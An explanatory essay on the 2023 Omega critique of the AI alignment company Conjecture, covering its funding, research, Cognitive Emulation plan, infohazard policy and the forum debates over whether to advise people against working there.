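# The 2023 Omega critique of Conjecture and the dispute over its undisclosed Cognitive Emulation plan

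## What was Conjecture in 2023, and what did the Omega post say about it?

Conjecture is an artificial intelligence company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in late 2021 to do AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. In June 2023 two anonymous authors published a long critique of the company under the shared pseudonym Omega. They posted it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement, and on LessWrong, an older forum where much alignment work is first published. Much of the money and staff for AI safety came from the EA movement at the time, so these readers' opinions mattered to Conjecture's hiring and fundraising.

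Omega criticized Conjecture's research, chief executive, fast growth and business plan. It also complained that outsiders could not properly judge Conjecture's new research direction, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), because the company was withholding the details.

### The company in June 2023

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023) reports that Conjecture received roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly as commercial investment. The backers Conjecture named included Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the investor Daniel Gross; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; Sam Bankman-Fried; and Arthur Breitman. Omega knew of no later funding round but did not rule one out.

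The company began with 4 people and had at least 22 by the time of the critique, a number Omega took from LinkedIn. Most of them joined in 2022. Leahy, the chief executive, had a computer science background and two years of professional machine learning experience. He and Black had helped found EleutherAI, a loose collective that built and released open language models. Alfour had the most management experience of the three, as chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the core software of the Tezos cryptocurrency.

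Conjecture did two kinds of research in 2022. The first was interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network are doing. The team published work on the "polytope lens", which describes a network by the regions within which it behaves linearly, and on sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that separate a model's internal activity into features. The second was conceptual research, best known for "simulator theory", which describes language models as systems that simulate many different characters and processes. Two people published the theory under the joint pseudonym janus.

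In November 2022 the company turned to CoEm, a proposal for AI that reasons in human-like steps people can follow. Staff left because of the change. The janus authors left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers followed, including Lee Sharkey, lead author of the sparse autoencoder post.

Conjecture also released Verbalize, an automatic transcription service, in early 2023, and Omega guessed that about a third of the team was working on products. Verbalize struck Omega as easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper, a free transcription model, though Omega knew of no detailed test. One commenter pointed out that Verbalize appeared to tell speakers apart, which Whisper does not do on its own.

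Outside its own research, Conjecture had a larger presence in the field than its size would suggest. Leahy talked to British policymakers and appeared often on podcasts and in the press. In 2022, Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers, at the company. Conjecture was also the fiscal sponsor (the legal and financial host) for the London activities of MATS and ARENA, two programmes that bring newcomers into AI safety. Omega expected these programmes to do good on balance, but worried that people hoping to take part in them would hesitate to criticise Conjecture.

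### Omega and the series

One of the two authors was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience. The other, who did most of the writing, was a non-technical member of the EA community. Conjecture was the second lab they critiqued, after Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment group. The series page, *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, sets the threshold for inclusion at more than $10 million a year in funding. Conjecture was borderline, with "roughly" $10 million for 2022.

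Omega said they wrote the post because of an imbalance of information. In reply to a reader, they argued that people new to the field tend to apply to prominent organisations, and that prominence follows funding, press coverage and volume of output. Criticism of the same organisations circulates in private conversations that junior people rarely hear. Omega defended the emphasis on negatives by saying that organisations already make the positive case for themselves when they recruit and raise money. They also considered the post fair to Conjecture, because a company with twenty staff and a $10 million budget could rebut weak arguments with a small part of its resources.

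The authors wrote that they stayed anonymous "to protect against retaliation". They gave up any credit for the work, and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Some of their sources had also asked for confidentiality, so for certain claims readers had to trust the anonymous authors' account of what unnamed people had told them.

### The charges and the recommendations

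Omega charged that:

- Conjecture's research was of low quality, with unclear assumptions and too low a bar for publication, and CoEm looked extremely hard to carry out.
- Leahy and the company had misrepresented themselves to outsiders. Omega also held that Leahy had fed race dynamics (competition that pushes developers to build stronger AI faster) through EleutherAI and its part in the rise of the image-generation company Stability AI, had overstated a 2019 attempt to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and had changed position on whether to release such models.
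- The company had grown too quickly, before it had promising results.
- It had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety.
- It dealt poorly with outsiders, reacting defensively to criticism and engaging too little with the wider machine learning field.

Omega recommended that:

- people should generally prefer a job at most other AI safety organisations;
- Conjecture should take care with policymakers, the media and other important parties, avoid acting unilaterally, and describe its own standing accurately;
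- it should get no further funding until it had dealt with the key concerns;
- the EA and AI safety communities should consider how far they wanted to legitimise it in the meantime, for instance through career fairs, event invitations and shared programmes.

On the last point, Omega said it did not want to shun Conjecture. It said people should keep reading the company's research if they found it worth their time, and it welcomed public debates with Conjecture's staff.

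### Draft, reply and edits

Before publication, Omega sent a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers. Conjecture's leadership declined to answer point by point, called the draft a "hit piece", and asked for a rewrite, either as a list of questions or with more balance. Omega refused the rewrite but printed the reply in full at the end of the post, with a note on what had changed because of it. Omega had made the section on Leahy more neutral in tone and removed both the figures for Conjecture's growth plans and a conversation about its original research priorities.

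The post appeared on LessWrong on 12 June. Over the following days, Omega revised the EA Forum version in response to comments, marking the substantive changes in dated footnotes. On 14 June it added a paragraph on hits-based research (trying many ideas, expecting most to fail and a few to matter greatly) and linked to specific questions readers had asked about CoEm. On 15 June it softened its summary of the job advice, gave an example of the governance structure it had in mind, and added a note urging readers to talk to other people and draw their own conclusions about the claims of misrepresentation. On 16 June it added a passage on the team's limited track record.

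The copy on LessWrong kept the earlier wording, which makes it possible to set the two side by side.

| Subject | LessWrong copy | EA Forum copy after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Working at Conjecture | "We would advise against working at Conjecture" | "We would generally recommend working at most other AI safety organizations above Conjecture" |
| Standard of the research | All of it together would "at best meet the much lower bar of a workshop paper" | All of it together would not meet the workshop bar |
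| Risk of doing harm | "plausible that Conjecture could end up being net-negative" | Omega removed the sentence |

Omega did soften its job advice. A commenter named Bruce had asked what someone should do with an offer from Conjecture and none from the places Omega preferred. Omega answered that Conjecture might be the best choice for the small fraction of people who were excited by CoEm, able to work with little mentorship, and confident they could resist pressure to work on capabilities (making AI more powerful). Omega included that answer in the revised text.

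Omega changed its judgement of the research in the opposite direction. In the LessWrong wording, Conjecture's combined output might just reach the level of a workshop paper, which is a short piece for a side event at a conference, with a lower bar for novelty than a main conference paper. In the revised wording, it falls short of that level. Omega's changelog describes this edit as a matter of clarity, but the new wording reads as harsher.

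### How the two forums received it

The EA Forum and LessWrong score posts by "karma", which is upvotes minus downvotes, with some users' votes counting more than others'. Early on, one commenter counted 113 karma for the post from 80 votes on the EA Forum and 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong, where upvotes and downvotes nearly cancelled out. Another commenter found 154 karma on the EA Forum and 24 on LessWrong.

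The post's LessWrong score was higher at first. Omega put it at about 30 karma from about 8 votes in the first few hours, in reply to a reader who thought it unfair that people were upvoting without commenting. Omega suggested that some of those voters might simply favour critical discussion and that some might be the post's own reviewers. If both counts are right, the next 58 or so votes lowered the score by a net 17 points.

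Commenters on the EA Forum offered several explanations for the gap. One suggested that Conjecture was culturally closer than almost any other AI safety organisation to the rationalist community, whose home is LessWrong. Another thought that criticism of Conjecture could feel to many rationalists like criticism of themselves, because they shared its beliefs that powerful AI would come soon and that catastrophe was likely. A third was surprised by the cultural explanation, because Conjecture is in London, far from the rationalist centre around Berkeley, and Leahy had said on a podcast that he didn't get on with rationalist culture. This commenter wondered whether the EA and rationalist communities simply take criticism differently, and noted that the Redwood critique had 338 karma on the EA Forum and 1 on LessWrong.

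The Redwood figures are weak support for that idea. Only 12 people had voted on the LessWrong copy, which Omega had posted several weeks late. A single score for a post with a dozen separate charges also cannot show which charges voters accepted. Omega made the same point and wished that readers could vote on individual claims.

Much of the written criticism was about method. A user called TheAthenians asked why Omega was writing critiques instead of evaluations, and said that a group of anonymous people looking for faults made the EA community feel hostile. Omega conceded that the word "critiques" might have given the wrong impression and promised that posts on other organisations would have a greater mix of positives and negatives. Another commenter, Pablo, objected to balancing and said Omega should stress good and bad as much as the evidence on each organisation warranted. Omega replied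 that it did not intend to balance its posts and simply had more mixed views of the organisations it would cover next. JWS praised Omega for sharing drafts in advance, but pointed out that its anonymous members could not use any trust they had earned in the field under their own names to back claims whose evidence stayed private.

A separate post, *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, went further and proposed that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations check the credentials, funding and biases of anonymous critics. The proposal has some merit, since it would have let readers learn whether Omega had a stake in the matter without learning who Omega was. But the post also came from a throwaway account, and a reader replied that if people needed a disguise even to criticise Omega, the fear of consequences was strong and Omega's choice to stay anonymous looked justified. The poster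 saw no inconsistency and offered to be verified if anyone set up the process.

### Omega's reflections and the end of the series

The non-technical author published some reflections within days. The reception had been "a lot more critical than I expected", Omega wrote. The authors had picked reviewers likely to disagree with them, but those reviewers shared background knowledge that the commenters lacked. After the Redwood post, the author had decided to state bottom-line opinions more plainly, despite some worry about seeming too negative, and people now found those opinions too strong. The author thought the Conjecture post was both too short, because it made too few explicit comparisons to other research, and too long, because newcomers needed so much context. Omega also regretted that Conjecture had not engaged more.

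The response was hard on Omega, who described a tough few days in *Omega's Shortform*, a running thread of notes on the EA Forum, and suspected that commenters would have chosen their words differently for named people. Replies there were kinder, though they varied. A reader whom Omega addressed as Oli strongly disagreed with both critiques, but had also been considering a post about Conjecture and thought the section on Leahy's character was the most important part. Another reader upvoted the post but found it more personally judgemental than the first one.

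Omega planned to recruit more typical readers as reviewers, hire a copyeditor and write an introduction explaining the purpose of the series. The introduction came out in July 2023, but the next critique, on Anthropic, apparently was never published. Omega's three posts on the EA Forum are the introduction and the critiques of Redwood and Conjecture, and its LessWrong account still had nothing on Anthropic in July 2026. Omega had announced "a short break", and a reader later wrote that they were sorry to see the series stop. Lack of time was one likely obstacle, as the non-technical author had earlier said that the critiques took a great deal of time and the technical co-author had little to spare.

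Omega judged that Anthropic had contributed far more to race dynamics than Conjecture had, but still listed Anthropic's alignment team among the better places to work. It left the fuller discussion of Anthropic to a later post, which never appeared.

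## How much of the Cognitive Emulation plan was public, and was it too vague to judge?

Conjecture published its plan on 25 February 2023, three and a half months before Omega's critique. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is fairly clear about what sort of AI the company wanted to build but contains almost nothing about how to build it. Conjecture nevertheless complained that Omega had not tried to engage with the company's current direction.

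### What Conjecture published

Conjecture objected to how developers make AI. They train one large neural network from end to end, add computing power, and get new abilities without understanding the algorithms behind them. Conjecture called any computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and wanted to use less of it. Its plan was to build systems from simpler parts that reason as people do.

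Conjecture used "emulation" to mean reproducing the logic of thought, not simulating neurons. Its CoEms therefore differ from the economist Robin Hanson's "ems", which are simulations of physical brains. An em is a black box, so people who trust it are trusting the process that copied the person. Conjecture wanted a finished system that people could understand directly. Any step could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its output matched what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Some Magic would remain in a CoEm, but its builders would know where. The company compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code that escapes the usual memory checks as "unsafe".

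Conjecture hoped that this understanding would let builders predict a CoEm's abilities and keep them within a human range, where existing laws and institutions work tolerably well. Developers often discover what an ordinary model can do only after they release it, as happened with GPT-3. As a test, Conjecture proposed that one should be able to replace the people in any scheme with CoEms without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves. It also expected CoEms to take on new tasks as readily as paid workers do, and thought designers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.

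Conjecture did not claim that CoEms would be aligned, and a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm with one. The company expected the main benefit to come at the next stage, when people would use these limited systems to speed up research on aligning much more capable AI. It hoped to reach that stage before anyone deployed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

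Conjecture wrote of its method that "we won't share much in terms of technical details for now". Its stated reason was that most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general systems they could.

### The chess example

Conjecture used chess to sum up its aim, saying that a CoEm should play well "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A club player rated about 1400 found this less reassuring than it sounds. The player looks a few moves ahead, but no further than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters look no further either. Practice with puzzles and games instead improves players' intuition about which moves and positions are good, and they cannot explain that intuition well enough to pass it on. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero seemed to this player to work the same way, combining opaque judgement with a little search, and learning this had made the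 player expect an AI catastrophe sooner.

The objection exposes a conflict in the plan, because Conjecture itself counted much of human intuition as Magic. A program that plays chess for human reasons therefore has a lot of Magic at its core. Programs with very little Magic, such as IBM's Deep Blue, rely on hand-built rules and an enormous search instead of human reasons. If the club player is right about AlphaZero, the plan has a further problem, because playing for human reasons does not limit a program to human strength.

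Conjecture had promised only to minimise and track Magic, which allowed some to remain. Leahy gave a fuller answer on the podcast Clearer Thinking on 22 June 2023, when the host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that scientists also make leaps they cannot explain. Leahy largely agreed. He said that reproducing intuition cleanly might take 50 years of research, so CoEms would leave it to language models. He wanted to copy the way people coordinate. Thousands of engineers contribute to a computer, he argued, and they have to explain their parts to one another in words, blueprints and source code. Each engineer uses intuition, but what they pass to one another is simple enough to check, so someone with enough patience could follow the whole process.

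This describes the plan better than chess does, because a chess move comes from one person's mind and leaves no chain of steps to inspect. It also makes safety depend on how much happens inside each step. People have some control if a language model makes many small judgements that they can check, but if it does most of the work in one step, the result is close to the black box that Conjecture wanted to avoid. The February post has no rule for how much intuition a single step may contain. A commenter on the proposal argued that splitting an AI into components does not by itself make it interpretable or easy to redirect, and that the designers would have to demonstrate each property for a particular architecture.

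### What readers asked, and what defenders answered

Many readers wanted an example. Garrett Baker asked for one concrete research path and suspected that alignment problems would appear once the plan became specific. Another reader guessed that Conjecture would take language models apart piece by piece until little Magic was left, and asked how far that could go. The one such result this reader had studied closely gave a clear match only for single-layer linear models. The bluntest commenter wrote that the text "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", and argued that little of the alignment problem would remain if anyone could follow the instruction "make non-magical, humanlike systems".

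Wei Dai disputed Conjecture's premise that society has long experience of building safe systems from human-level parts. Corporations are made up of humans, and their leaders were racing one another to build AI, so Conjecture's reason for secrecy was evidence against its premise. Someone replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than in Victorian times, so people may have learned a little.

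In *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, three readers asked how understanding a system today would reveal what it could do later, since a complete account of a two-year-old's brain would not tell you what that person could do at thirty. They also doubted that humans are easy to redirect, because it is very hard to change the goals of a neighbour as clever and powerful as you are.

Other questions were about strategy, such as whether CoEms could compete with ordinary deep learning and, if not, whether the plan needed governments to ban everything else. One reader who liked the approach thought it would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream AI might become catastrophically dangerous in about five. This reader roughly estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Another thought that a small company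 does the most good by making parts others can use, as Conjecture had done with interpretability, whereas CoEm would be useful only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

Several people asked about speed and copying. A single CoEm working at human speed offers little that an employer couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would form a very different system. One commenter, after talking to a Conjecture employee, said the company apparently had no plan for aligning that system as a whole. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* argues that society depends on human slowness in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, autocrats survive partly because protesters need time to organise, and CoEms that coordinate in seconds would remove that limit. The change might be welcome, but people could no longer rely on ordinary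 intuitions about how societies behave.

One defender of the proposal thought it deserved credit for being different and "not obviously bad" in a field where nobody knew what would work. Someone answered the charge that Conjecture had started too late by saying that a rival human genome project began about seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. The reader who worried about timing still thought CoEms would be far easier to control than people, since their operators could edit them, reset their memories and run them through the same test thousands of times. Another thought the proposal offered a rule that legislators could understand, that an AI may do only what you could pay an employee to do.

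Conjecture expected to leave most human values out of CoEms, so any safety would have to come from the limits on their abilities and from the people using them. The plan therefore fits poorly with a commenter's suggestion that even fast CoEms would probably not kill everyone if they kept something like human values.

### Did Conjecture answer?

Omega wrote that Conjecture had not addressed requests for a concrete research path, its strategic assumptions, and enough detail to judge whether the plan could work. The discussions support this. In the comments on the proposal, other readers discussed some of the questions, but nobody supplied the missing details. Under *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a reply evidently from Conjecture promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A later commenter asked whether the company still planned to write it and got no answer there.

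Conjecture's complaint also has some merit. Omega gave CoEm two short paragraphs and gave much more space to research the company had already moved on from. Omega defended this by saying that little about the new direction was public, which was true of the written material. But ten days after the critique appeared, Leahy explained a good deal about CoEm to Clearer Thinking without revealing anything that looks like a technical secret.

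Leahy's main example was a user who asks an AI for a computer program but can't read code. GPT-4 will write the program and explain it if asked. The explanation may be unrelated to how the model arrived at the code, and a second attempt may produce a quite different explanation. A finished CoEm would return the program with a trace of the reasoning that produced it, and the user could open any step to see the evidence and logic behind it. Leahy called this system hypothetical and was not certain it would work.

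Conjecture could have posted this explanation for the people who had been asking since February. Omega could probably have got it by sending the list of questions Conjecture had requested. Both share the blame for the thin public discussion, but Conjecture deserves most of it because it had promised answers and was asking people to fund it and work for it.

### Secret, undefined or infeasible?

Critics of CoEm often ran together three complaints that need different evidence. The plan was partly secret, as Conjecture openly said.

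It is harder to settle whether the plan was undefined. The aim was specific enough to rule out some systems, such as one that failed the swap test or gave made-up explanations of its own reasoning. But nobody had said how to measure a "human range" of abilities, and Leahy's description of the aim changed. He first told Greenberg that CoEms would be as smart as humans "and no smarter". Greenberg objected that even old chess programs are superhuman at one thing. Leahy then preferred to say that a CoEm "solves problems the way humans solve them", and expected it to beat people in some respects, for instance because it doesn't sleep. This second description limits a CoEm's methods, which is easier to defend than a limit on its abilities but protects people less, because human methods at great speed could still produce results that no institution can handle.

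Omega called the project incredibly ambitious and doubted that it was tractable. Some commenters went further and thought CoEms would be harder to build than AGI, because the plan resembled the hand-designed AI that researchers had tried before deep learning overtook it. The comparison is fair but doesn't settle the question, since Leahy planned to use language models for the intuitive steps that older systems could not manage. Readers in 2023 had good reason to doubt the plan but too little information to rule it out. The evidence supported Omega's summary that the work looked extremely challenging.

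### The infohazard policy

Conjecture withheld the details under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022. The policy covers information that could bring AGI closer, such as code or theories that make networks train faster. Even Conjecture's interest in a known technique for faster training could count. One reader asked why anyone would hide a method for controlling AI. The reason is probably that CoEm was also a way of building capable systems, and if it worked, a competitor might copy the useful parts and drop the limits.

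Conjecture's rules limited secrets to those who needed them, because a secret is less likely to be kept as more people learn it. If each of 30 people keeps a secret with probability 99%, all of them keep it with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each, the figure is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Project leaders and an "infohazard coordinator" classed each project as secret (open to named individuals), private (open to certain groups) or public. Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities would start as secret. Ideally, staff outside a secret project would not know how many such projects existed.

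Leahy was the coordinator, with access to every secret and private project, and Alfour was next in line. Omega worried that only Leahy, as chief executive, could see everything. Staff might not know whether their company was adding to AI risk, which would make it harder for them to object. Omega pointed out that employees can be a check on technology companies. Protests by Google's staff led it to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI programme, and some of the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were worried about OpenAI's contribution to risk. Omega did not know how much of Conjecture's work was secret, so it was unsure how serious the problem was.

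Several commenters counted the policy in Conjecture's favour. One said that merely having it put the company "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic. Another argued that a single gatekeeper is dangerous only if that person can gain from betraying everyone else, and that nobody gains from a disaster that kills them too. The second commenter worried more about careless employees who leave and start their own projects.

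That argument deals with betrayal, but a chief executive can also be honestly mistaken about which research is safe, and siloed staff are badly placed to notice. Under the policy, all members of a project must agree before it becomes less secret, the whole company reviews the rules every quarter, and Alfour judges the case if anyone suspects Leahy of a deliberate leak. These safeguards mostly protect against leaks and unclear rules, and give nobody besides Leahy the full picture. When the policy came out, a commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, suggested that two people should know all the secrets, if only so that the chief executive has someone to discuss strategy with. That arrangement would have been better, because it would have met much of Omega's concern with little loss of secrecy. Staff could still judge the company's general direction despite the silos,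 since a number of them left after the turn to CoEm.

Omega's other objection was that the policy had "no legal force". In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega wrote that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it, and advised readers to treat it as a short-term stance, given his earlier changes of position on releasing models. One critic of the post replied that a voluntary policy is still better than none. That is true, but Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, so it could bind them by contract while its owners stayed free to drop it.

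Omega advised Conjecture to publish more unless it had specific infohazards in mind, and otherwise to show the details to a few trusted researchers. Conjecture's rules already allowed this. A secret project's list of members could include outsiders, and staff had to consult trusted people outside the company before making private work public. External reviewers had commented on the February post before it was published. Conjecture could have named a few people who had seen the technical plan and let them say whether it was serious, without publishing the plan itself.

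### The later versions

A month after the dispute, Conjecture put out a more specific description. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), dated July, lists four things the design avoids:

- **Uncapped scaling.** Conjecture would build libraries of human-level "AI macros", supported by efficient models with a specific purpose, and would not rely on the most intelligent model possible.
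- **Autonomous agents or swarms.** A person stays in the loop, and the wider system builds a module for each task.
- **Big black boxes.** Designers spell out the human reasoning behind a task and use the most specific model that can do each part.
- **Unsupervised optimisation of a whole policy.** Gradient descent, the standard training method, may help a system learn about the world, but should not shape its behaviour from start to finish.

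Conjecture argued that such a design would replace the risk of misalignment with the risk of misuse, because the developers would know what the system could do and users could step in. The introduction and Leahy's interview answered some of the earlier questions.

| Question | What Leahy or Conjecture had said by July 2023 |
|---|---|
| What are the building blocks? | Specialised language models, ordinary software and people |
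| What happens to intuition? | Language models handle it, between steps that people can check |
| What about many fast copies? | No swarms, and a person in the loop; Conjecture set no limit on speed |
| Can it compete with deep learning? | It would be less powerful than superintelligence by design, but more reliable and easier to correct |
| Does the plan need outside help to slow AI down? | Leahy told Clearer Thinking that coordination and slowing AI were very important |
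| How would one forecast later abilities? | Developers should always have a clear overview; the introduction gives no method |
| What is an example of an experiment? | None in the introduction |

The July text makes it much harder to call CoEm undefined, because a reader could check whether a product broke one of the four constraints. The text contains no evidence that the approach works, and the constraint on swarms addresses the fast-copy problem only if customers and competitors accept it too.

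By December 2024 the founders were calling their goal "cognitive software". Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, defined it as anything you could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well, but that programmers can't yet express in traditional code. They wanted engineers to develop, test and maintain such programs as they do other software. Their definition gives a far more usable account of "human range" than the February 2023 one, because it starts from tasks people already give one another.

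Leahy and Alfour's main illustration was a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database. Its code had become so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests, which took days. They argued that AI was worse because engineers can at least test parts of a database separately, which nobody can do with the inside of a neural network. They also argued that simpler systems would make it possible to hold people responsible. A court can find a line of code that demotes posts by an ethnic minority and identify who wrote it, but it can't do this with a recommendation system that learned the bias from data.

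These practical reasons for a customer to choose a CoEm-like product partly answer the question about competition. The same essay also explains why that question is hard. Leahy and Alfour wrote that in most engineering, people who don't understand what they are building soon get stuck, whereas AI developers can keep gaining capabilities by adding data and computing power. A company that insists on understanding each step gives up a shortcut that its competitors can still use.

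## Was Conjecture's research weak, and did that justify advising people not to work there?

Omega could learn little about CoEm, so it judged Conjecture mainly by the research the company had published in 2022. Most of that research was thin by academic standards, and Conjecture itself called it weak. This gave newcomers a fair reason to look elsewhere first, but it didn't show that nobody should take a job there. Omega barely discussed the output that later mattered most, a short report on sparse autoencoders.

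### The research in dispute

Conjecture's best-known output was janus's post on simulators. A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next fragment of a text. To write, it makes a prediction, adds it to the text and repeats. Alignment researchers had usually sorted advanced AI into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools. Janus argued that GPT is none of these. They called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compared the simulator to the laws of physics and the simulacra to things that obey those laws. On this view, a bad answer from GPT may reflect the character that the prompt produced rather than a limit of the model, and another prompt may get a better answer.

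The polytope lens addressed a different problem: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its function hard to identify. In many networks, each linear region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape, and corresponds to one combination of active and inactive neurons. Conjecture's team found that polytopes mixed unrelated meanings less than neurons did.

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues tried another way to separate the meanings. Results from Anthropic had suggested that networks hold more features than they have neurons, by letting the features overlap. In Sharkey, Millidge and Braun's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), the team built artificial data out of features it already knew, and trained a small network to find them. For each set of neuron activity x, the network produces a list of feature strengths h and a reconstruction x̂,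 and training minimises roughly

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. The network therefore has to represent each example with only a few features. This simple method recovered the known features in the artificial data.

In another post, Conjecture's researchers applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to a language model's weight matrices. SVD splits a matrix into separate directions ranked by strength, and the researchers wanted to see whether those directions matched concepts a person would recognise.

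### How good was it?

In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega placed the work below workshop standard for several reasons. It thought the posts left their hypotheses unclear, did not state how confident their authors were, and relied on cherry-picked evidence. Many observations were isolated, and nobody had tested them in other settings. Conjecture had no peer-reviewed articles. Omega recommended internal peer review and a standard checklist for reproducible machine learning.

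Omega preferred two papers by Redwood Research. One traced how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence, and the other proposed a way to test such explanations. The comparison is fair, because Redwood had received similar funding and also hired mostly people without research experience in machine learning. Omega also compared Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose founder, Paul Christiano, had helped develop methods for training AI from human preferences. This comparison is less even, because ARC's theory team had three people and its main output was also conceptual.

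Conjecture had already judged its own research harshly in a November 2022 retrospective, writing that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment (Conjecture, 2022). It called the practical utility of polytopes "negligible" and regretted the months it had spent on the simulators post, which experienced researchers had not found helpful. But the company was asking whether its work had reduced the danger from AI, and a good workshop paper could fail that test, so the admission doesn't settle whether the work could have met Omega's lower bar.

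Conjecture thought it had polished its work too much, partly to impress funders, and promised to publish rougher work more often, whereas Omega found the posts hard to follow and wanted a higher standard. Ben Pace, commenting on Conjecture's retrospective on the Alignment Forum (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), appreciated its candour and thought janus's posts were "pretty thoughtful".

Omega wrote that the simulators post ends with speculation, for example that an AI which adopts the persona of a superintelligence will simply be superintelligent. Janus objected that the post neither ends that way nor makes that claim anywhere, and the text supports this. The post closes with research questions and an appendix comparing types of model, and it explicitly limits a simulated agent's competence to the power of the model. The nearest passage quotes a user who told an AI to simulate a "supersmart"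 version of itself and got a correct answer, but janus warned there that such prompts may draw out far less than the model can do.

This was a serious error, because it was the only specific example Omega gave of overconfidence in the post, and the sentence is still in the EA Forum version. Omega's broader complaint is better supported, since the simulators post relies mostly on analogy and its authors' long experience with GPT-3, and includes very little testing. The post did have some informal review, since janus thanked eight people for comments on drafts.

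Other readers disagreed about the quality of the work. Mishka, a commenter with no tie to Conjecture, called simulator theory the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Another thought the company was "hopelessly confused and doomed to fail", but had cited its research in several posts and wouldn't have if the work were poor. A third, who knew some of the founders from the early days of EleutherAI, shared some of Omega's frustrations. Only a few posts had met their expectations, including the polytope lens and one on how a capable AI might evade interpretability methods. This opinion is probably the most telling of the three, because the commenter considered Leahy a friend.

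### Can early output count against hits-based research?

The most useful discussion was between two alignment researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah. Hobbhahn had doubts about CoEm and said he had no stake in defending Conjecture, but he thought Omega's criticism of its output was unfair. As he understood it, the company had finished the polytope project, been unhappy with its speed, and switched to research sprints of about two weeks, publishing the results as preliminary findings. He argued that a lab that makes risky bets in the hope of a few big successes will have little to show before the first one, and that punishing it for this would push everyone towards small, safe projects.

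Shah asked how funders were supposed to decide in that case, since anyone can claim to be doing hits-based research and funders can't support everyone who does. He said that if there were reasons to expect a hit from this team, Hobbhahn should name them so that Omega could respond.

Hobbhahn replied that if someone asked him whether to give Shah $10 million to run a research group, he would look at Shah's past results, but he would mostly be betting on Shah's judgement and on how the group would work. He agreed that Conjecture's output had been unimpressive, but credited the company with responding by working faster and looking for more hits. He also pointed out that a cynic could dismiss ARC's theory work as a few nice framings of the problem, but he believed in ARC because its process made sense.

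Omega replied that ARC also had Christiano's record, and that even if Conjecture copied ARC's process exactly, Omega would still prefer ARC, person for person. It thought $10 million and twenty people was a lot to devote to speculation, and asked Hobbhahn when a lab should start to show results. He did not name a threshold, but he disputed the scale, because he understood that only about eight people had worked on the public research, and not all of the time. Eight people is under three times the size of ARC's theory team, while Conjecture's full staff of 22 was about seven times that team's size.

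Hobbhahn and Omega also disagreed about how to count successes. Hobbhahn thought the SVD and sparse-coding posts were valuable, though less influential than the best work from Redwood and Anthropic. He noted that three people had produced such work in two weeks. Omega answered that the cost of a successful project must include the cost of the failed ones, which is correct for a funder, who pays for both. Hobbhahn also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of those two posts, and Omega said this improved its opinion of the work.

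Shah and Omega were right that early output counts, though it is weak evidence when a lab is a year old. Hobbhahn was right that a lab's response to failure counts too. But nobody in the exchange pointed out that janus and much of the interpretability team had left by June 2023, so the people who had adopted the better process were mostly gone. Many of the people behind the 2022 posts had left too, so Omega's evidence and Hobbhahn's both gave little indication of what a new employee would find.

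### Does advice against an employer need stronger evidence?

Hobbhahn at first thought that telling alignment researchers not to join Conjecture required "an extremely high bar of evidence". He worried that an inexperienced reader would simply not apply. Shah said he had privately given people similar advice on less evidence, and didn't accept that public advice should need much more.

Shah then asked whether Hobbhahn would demand strong evidence from someone who publicly recommended a lab and, if not, what justified the difference. Shah could think of two reasons to go easier on positive advice: new organisations need encouragement to start at all, and enthusiasm motivates people. But he thought incentives outweighed both, because every organisation has reason to recommend itself, while critics gain little and may suffer for speaking up. An organisation will also correct mistakes in a case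 against it, but nobody has much reason to correct mistakes in its favour. Since people accept a bare "it's a great place" without complaint, Shah concluded that negative advice should also need almost no evidence.

This persuaded Hobbhahn that negative advice needs no stronger evidence than positive advice, and made him more convinced that Omega's recommendation had been appropriate. His view went from "this was unjustified" to "they should have used different wording". He still wanted both kinds of advice to include conditions where these would matter to the reader, and he still thought that a long, researched post carries more weight than a passing comment. He didn't withdraw his defence of hits-based research.

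Shah's argument about the burden of proof is persuasive, but he expected the organisation to correct errors, and Conjecture had refused to answer the critique point by point. The error about the simulators post came to light because a former employee objected. Even if Shah is right that critics may give advice on thin evidence, the advice could still be wrong.

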